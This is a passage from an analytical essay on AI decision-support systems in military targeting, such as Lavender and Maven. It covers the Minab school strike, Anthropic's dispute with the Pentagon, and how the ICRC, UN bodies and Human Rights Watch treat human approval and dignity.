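People inside a building are in a different position from the men on Lavender's list. Nobody reduced the children at Minab to a score, because they did not appear in the targeting data at all. Their families can complain that the people who approved the strike did too little to find out who might be there, but not that the grounds for killing the children were too general, since no one had any grounds concerning them. The failure to check may be ordinary negligence, but it can also be a failure of recognition, because someone who gives weight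 to the lives of possible bystanders has a reason to check before firing.

The distinction is less clear for moving targets. A launcher driving along a road is an object with a crew, like a tank. Jones also describes systems that nominate targets by looking for suspicious patterns in who meets and talks with whom. When software selects people this way, all five questions apply, whether the target is listed as a man or as the house where he is staying.

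### Software that finds the school

A search for civilians might have saved the children at Minab. An analyst preparing hundreds of files under time pressure won't look up every building online, but software can do it in seconds. It could have found the school's website, its entry in Iranian business listings, or the analyst's remarks in the other system. Kahn's argument for accurate machines is strong here, because someone who doesn't know a school is there cannot decide to spare it.

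Sparing someone is also a way of respecting them. If software finds a school and an officer cancels the strike because there are children inside, the officer recognises those children in Darwall's sense, though the software doesn't. Anyone who cares about dignity, even someone who would never let software approve a strike, should therefore want reviewers to have this tool.

This argument directly supports software that removes targets. It also supports software that nominates targets, but only if nominating from current data is more accurate than the old method. That is plausible for places like Minab, where the old method was a list that people had failed to update for about a decade. A system that started from recent images and public records might not have nominated the school.

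The available accuracy figures are less encouraging. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions such as poor visibility. In 2021, an experimental Air Force system was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. But both sets of figures predate the Iran war by years and concern finding objects, a different task from noticing that a building has a school's website. They are a good reason to test a search for civilians before relying on it, but they don't justify skipping the search.

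Palantir has since added such a check to Maven. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it reviews intelligence again for reasons to disqualify a target, including reasons people may have missed, and that it has caught some anomalies. Without figures, outsiders can't tell how many anomalies the check misses.

The same system that flags reasons not to strike can also add targets to the queue faster, and reviewers need time to act on its warnings. Suppose it flags 50 of the 1,000 files in the earlier example and each takes two hours to resolve. That uses 100 of the reviewers' 400 hours and leaves about 19 minutes for each of the other files. The extra review would be worth the time, but a commander who wants all 1,000 targets by morning will be tempted to ignore the flags. Cohen's sources say commanders had warnings before Minab and bypassed them.

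Those warnings were about old intelligence in general, whereas a message identifying a particular building as a primary school, with a link to its website, would be much harder to ignore. But a more specific tool could also make reviewers less careful with the files it doesn't flag, as happened with the computer aid in Skitka's experiment. The Pentagon would need to treat the absence of a flag as one piece of evidence and still keep people whose job is to look for civilians. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, though it is unclear whether they would have caught the mistake.

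### Where Anthropic drew its line

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerns the same distinction as the official reply. In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons and sought to bar their use for mass surveillance of Americans. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Its objection to fully autonomous weapons did not rule out Claude's reported use in Maven, where a person approves each strike.

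Villar, an international law researcher, asks in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* whether that person is the safeguard the company's line suggests. She accepts that refusing to support unsupervised weapons may have ethical value. But she argues that software which produces finished target profiles can undermine human judgement as much as an autonomous weapon does, because the software leaves out the context an officer needs to decide whether an attack is lawful. She does not object to tools that only present information and leave the assessment to a person.

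A defender of Anthropic's line can say that an approver can at least reject a bad nomination, whereas nobody can when a weapon attacks by itself. The difference is real if the approver has the time and information to notice the model's mistakes. The line is also easy to state in a contract, while a company could hardly verify from outside how carefully officers read each file.

Villar's distinction is the better one for the dignity objection, but Claude's reported tasks fall on both sides of it. Summarising documents presents information, at least if the summary is fair. Ranking targets and drafting the legal case for attacking them do part of the officer's thinking for him. The military could instead have the model write the strongest case against each strike, which an officer would have to answer in his own words before approving the strike. That would show him facts about civilians, but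 at a thousand targets a day he might not have time to write a meaningful answer.

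## What the Red Cross and United Nations bodies ask of AI-assisted targeting

Diplomats separate autonomous weapons from decision support, much as Anthropic did. They have discussed the weapons for more than a decade but have only recently begun to discuss decision support. Official bodies raise dignity mostly as an objection to autonomous weapons. For decision support, they rely mainly on the law that protects civilians. The clearest exception is a 2025 report by experts who advise the UN Human Rights Council.

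### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps interpret the law of war, set out an ethical case for human control in 2018. It argued that how people die in war matters as well as whether they die, including how the decision to kill them is made. In its view, people who effectively hand that decision to a machine undermine the dignity of the fighters they attack and the civilians they endanger. The ICRC concluded that a strike must be linked closely enough to a person's intention for that person to be morally responsible for it.

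The ICRC was writing about autonomous weapons, but its reasoning also applies to some human approvals. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes has arguably handed the decision to the software, even though he is recorded as the approver.

In May 2021, the ICRC asked states for a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and any that target people. States would restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting what they can target and where and for how long they can be used, and by requiring people to supervise them and be able to switch them off. The reason for the first ban is mainly legal, since a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot confine them to lawful targets. The ICRC based the ban on targeting people on ethics as well as on the need to protect civilians and fighters who are captured, surrendering or incapacitated.

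These rules would bar a machine from firing by itself at men who match a target profile, however accurate the machine was, but would let an army bomb men who match the same profile if an officer approved each strike. Like Anthropic's line, this limit is easy to check, but it may leave out much of what worried the people who drafted it.

The ICRC addressed decision support separately, in a 2024 report with the Geneva Academy, a law institute, on AI in decisions about the use of force. There it treats accuracy as partly a point in the software's favour, because gathering and analysing information faster can help people spare civilians. Its requirements for users are mainly legal. A person must judge whether the target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and may use the software's output only as an aid. The ICRC took the same approach in its 2025 submission to the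 UN Secretary-General on military AI. Dignity plays a much smaller part in this work than in the 2018 paper.

Another 2024 ICRC publication, by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, is about automation bias. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the bias is worst when the output fits what the user already expects.

### The Human Rights Council's advisers

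The UN Human Rights Council (2022) asked its Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts, to study what new military technologies mean for human rights. In its July 2025 report, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain*, the committee writes that relying on algorithms to classify and target people encourages armies to reduce human life to data. In its view, this weakens or excludes the moral considerations that belong to human judgement, and conflicts with human dignity. It cites Heyns's 2017 paper in support.

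The committee makes this point about new military technologies in general, so it applies to Lavender as well as to weapons that fire by themselves. The committee also addresses AI that supports human decisions under a separate heading, where it says that dignity must govern every stage of such a system, from design to use. This is the most direct statement from any of these bodies that the dignity objection can still apply when a human approves the strike.

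However, the committee uses "dignity" in two senses. In the passage that cites Heyns, treating a person as data violates dignity. In the passage on decision support, dignity means that everyone counts equally, and the committee's main worry is discrimination. Its example is software that mistakes a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon. Better training data could fix that mistake, and the system would then treat disabled people as well as it treats everyone else, but it might still treat everyone as data.

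The committee also doesn't say how much an approver has to do. It says the main difficulty is working out whether, and to what extent, international law requires human oversight of targeting. An army could therefore accept everything the committee says about dignity and still not know whether an approver who spends twenty seconds on a target has done enough.

Some governments don't think the Council should be working on this. In its *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (2025), India's Permanent Mission repeated India's concerns about the topic, which India thinks belongs under the law of war and in the Geneva talks on conventional weapons. Those talks don't cover decision support, so moving the topic there would leave it out.

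### Two sets of resolutions in New York

The UN General Assembly also deals with autonomous weapons and decision-support systems separately. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. When a committee debated the draft, Egypt's representative said an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Advocates of decision support could agree, because they say a person keeps control.

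The resolution asked Secretary-General António Guterres for a report, which he published in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) describes it as covering ethical, legal and security concerns and including submissions from more than 73 countries. Guterres has called machines that can kill without human involvement morally repugnant. In the report, he urged states to agree a treaty by 2026. It would ban weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of war, and it would regulate the others. The Assembly returned to the subject in 2024 and again in December 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6.

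On military AI more broadly, the UN has mostly collected opinions. The Secretary-General's 2025 report summarises governments' submissions without affecting their individual positions. The General Assembly then voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the five opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Israel and the United States are also the countries whose use of targeting software is best documented.

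Human rights law stayed largely at the margins of the June 2026 exchanges, although it has become a central reference point for governing AI elsewhere, according to Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026). That weakens the dignity objection in particular. The law of war forbids "outrages upon personal dignity", but the rule protects people who are not fighting or have stopped, above all prisoners. The claim that an army can violate a fighter's dignity by the way it selects him as a target has more support in human rights law.

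### What the Geneva conference decided

Negotiators on autonomous weapons work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2026 they seemed to be making progress. During one week in March, the number of states ready to negotiate from a draft text rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. On 4 September the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, as its chair told a United Nations (2026) meeting.

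The convention's review conference in November was supposed to build on this. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The proposal failed because the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 countries wanted them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI ‘Killer Robots’* (2026).

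Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC reminded governments that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

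Even a binding treaty in 2028 would probably not cover Lavender, because the negotiators' rules would apply only to autonomous weapons, and an army can avoid them by having a person approve each strike. If those rules become strict, armies will have a reason to add an approver to systems that would otherwise be covered, but the treaty will give them no reason to allow that person any time to consider the strike.

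### Meaningful human control

The idea of "meaningful human control" could close this gap. Article 36, the British organisation that later published Brehm's note, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The word "meaningful" gives the phrase its appeal, because a person who presses a button without knowing what will happen has control in a sense, but hardly meaningful control. Heyns also accepted a human decision only if it involved meaningful control.

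Governments agree that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but the Advisory Committee found no agreed standard for how much. Governments also disagree on what to call it. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, one delegation wants to ban systems that allow neither meaningful human control nor context-appropriate human judgement and control ("CAHJC"). The second term makes explicit that the amount of control may vary with the situation. That flexibility is sensible for a ship under missile attack, but it also allows an army to argue that its own context calls for very little judgement.

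Most of the practical proposals restrict what the weapon may attack, where, and for how long. These limits make sense when nobody will check the target again after launch. They do little to help a person approving a target, who may be reviewing a single house on a known street and still not know why the man inside is on the list. To apply the standard to decision support, states would have to specify what the approver must know and be able to do.

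### Proposals to stop

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, has published separate arguments on autonomous weapons and decision support. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons violate dignity, in policing as well as war, because they reduce people to data points. In its 2026 briefing, which covers only decision support, Human Rights Watch lists dignity among the rights at stake and says that many of its concerns about autonomous weapons carry over. But it bases its case on three other complaints: armies adopt these systems before they can test them properly, attack too fast to take precautions, and weaken the judgement that the law requires.

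| Document | Does it cover strikes that a person approves? | What it asks of people | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2018 | Not directly | Keep a human intention behind each use of force | Dignity and moral responsibility |
| ICRC, 2021 | No | Supervise the weapon and be able to stop it; never let it target people | Ethics and law |
| ICRC, 2024 | Yes | Make the legal judgements themselves | Law, and accuracy |
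| Advisory Committee, 2025 | Yes | Oversee the system, to an extent it leaves open | Human rights, including dignity |
| Human Rights Watch, 2025 | No | Keep meaningful control | Human rights, including dignity |
| Human Rights Watch, 2026 | Yes | Decide after informed deliberation, at a pace people can manage | Law; dignity is one right among several |

The two Human Rights Watch publications probably differ for tactical reasons. A campaigner who tells a general that his software violates the enemy's dignity can expect an argument about philosophy, but a complaint that his staff have no time to verify targets appeals to a duty he already accepts. However, the general can fully answer that complaint by verifying his targets, which would leave the dignity objection unanswered.

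Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions" until rules are in place. Article 36 has called for a halt to generating targets with AI. These demands could have different effects on a system like SKYNET. If a score only starts an investigation, and officers later decide on separate evidence, an army could claim that the score was not the basis for the decision. A halt to generating targets would also rule out using the score to start an investigation, if it covers leads as well as finished nominations. The stricter rule is easier to enforce, but it would stop analysts from using software only to find leads, which is the use that least offends dignity.

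In 2025, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun compared the two kinds of system for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and recommended policies for both. Human Rights Watch draws on their work to distinguish the two, but warns against treating AI as a single weapon that governments can define and regulate on its own. Maven, for example, combines many programs and data streams, so a treaty that covered only the last step would miss most of what they do.

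### Is existing law enough?

Russia has long argued in Geneva that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The United States has said that the law of war does not require any fixed amount of human control. Both positions are easier to defend for decision support, where a person still makes the final decision. The law places its duties on people, and an officer cannot transfer those duties to a program. The UN mission that examined the Minab strike concluded under existing law that the United States had failed to verify its target. A hasty ban might also have kept the army from using software that could have found the school.

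Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC regards the duty as customary law that binds them too. If Lavender's reviewers checked only the target's voice, and nobody examined the evidence at another stage, the Israeli army very probably broke this existing rule.

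One weakness is that an officer may be unable to do what the law requires. Human Rights Watch points out that a user often cannot tell when a system's inference is unreliable, because the model is too complex, its maker keeps it secret, or nobody documented what went into it. The officer then conscientiously applies the law to information he cannot check. Holding him responsible afterwards would be unfair and would not help the person he killed.

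Existing law also does little for a real fighter, since Article 57 does not require an officer to consider whether a lawful target should die. A government can coherently reply that armies owe an enemy fighter no such consideration, but it would then be rejecting this part of the dignity objection, not showing that human approval satisfies it.

Some lawyers think dignity is already part of the law through the Martens clause. This old provision protects people in cases no treaty covers, under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The Advisory Committee reports that supporters of a ban rely on the clause, others think it supports regulation instead, and opponents question its legal force. A court could use it to require more of the person who approves a strike. For now, an army's lawyer could advise against relying on it without being obviously wrong.

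### An approval desk

An invented example shows what these demands would mean in practice. Two officers share a ten-hour shift. Software has flagged 60 men as members of an armed group. All are believed to be at home, and none is known to be preparing an attack. The commander wants 60 decisions by the end of the shift, which gives each officer 20 minutes per file. But a proper check takes 45 minutes, because the officers have to establish who has been carrying the man's phone and whether his contacts have an innocent explanation.

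| | Binding law | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time per target | No minimum, but enough to do everything feasible to verify | A speed and scale that people can cope with |
| Underlying evidence | Somebody must verify the target; no rule says that the approver must see the raw data | Systems whose outputs people can explain and trace |
| Power to reject | Someone must cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected | Informed deliberation, so that nobody automates the decision in practice |
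| Record of reasons | No general duty to write reasons for each strike | Auditing, reporting and review after the attack |

The recommendations in the table come from Human Rights Watch and don't bind an army. General Assembly resolutions, ICRC positions and the Advisory Committee's findings aren't binding either, although states can turn any of them into law or military orders.

At 45 minutes each, the officers can finish 26 files. The commander could argue that a longer check isn't feasible, since the law lets him take military circumstances into account and he has only two officers. Human Rights Watch answers that an army may not create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This rule isn't explicit in the treaty, but it is a reasonable interpretation, because a commander could otherwise escape the duty by asking for more targets. Because none of the 60 men is about to attack,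 the officers should leave the other 34 files undecided. If drone footage then shows one of the men setting up a mortar, they can decide on him in a minute, because they have direct evidence of what he is doing.

The officers could rely on a colleague's report of the intercepted calls, but a summary written by the software that nominated the target would not be an independent check.

Officers who approve targets plainly need the power to reject a man when the evidence doesn't show that he is a fighter, but none of the rules or recommendations in the table expressly lets them spare a man who has been shown to be one. Suppose an officer learns that a target is a cook who has packed his bags and is leaving the group the next morning. An army could follow Article 57, adopt the recommendations in the table, and still order the officer to approve every lawful target. The ICRC's 2018 argument about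 human agency comes closest to giving him a choice, but the ICRC did not turn it into a rule for people in his position.

A written record would make the biggest difference for the least effort. An entry that reads "score 91, male voice" shows the officer had no reason of his own for the strike. If the entry says the man himself used the phone on three named dates and was filmed handing out ammunition, an investigator or the next officer who handles the file can check each claim. The record loses most of its value if a language model drafts it, as Claude reportedly did with legal justifications in the Iran campaign, because 60 well-written entries would then look the same whether or not anyone had read the files.
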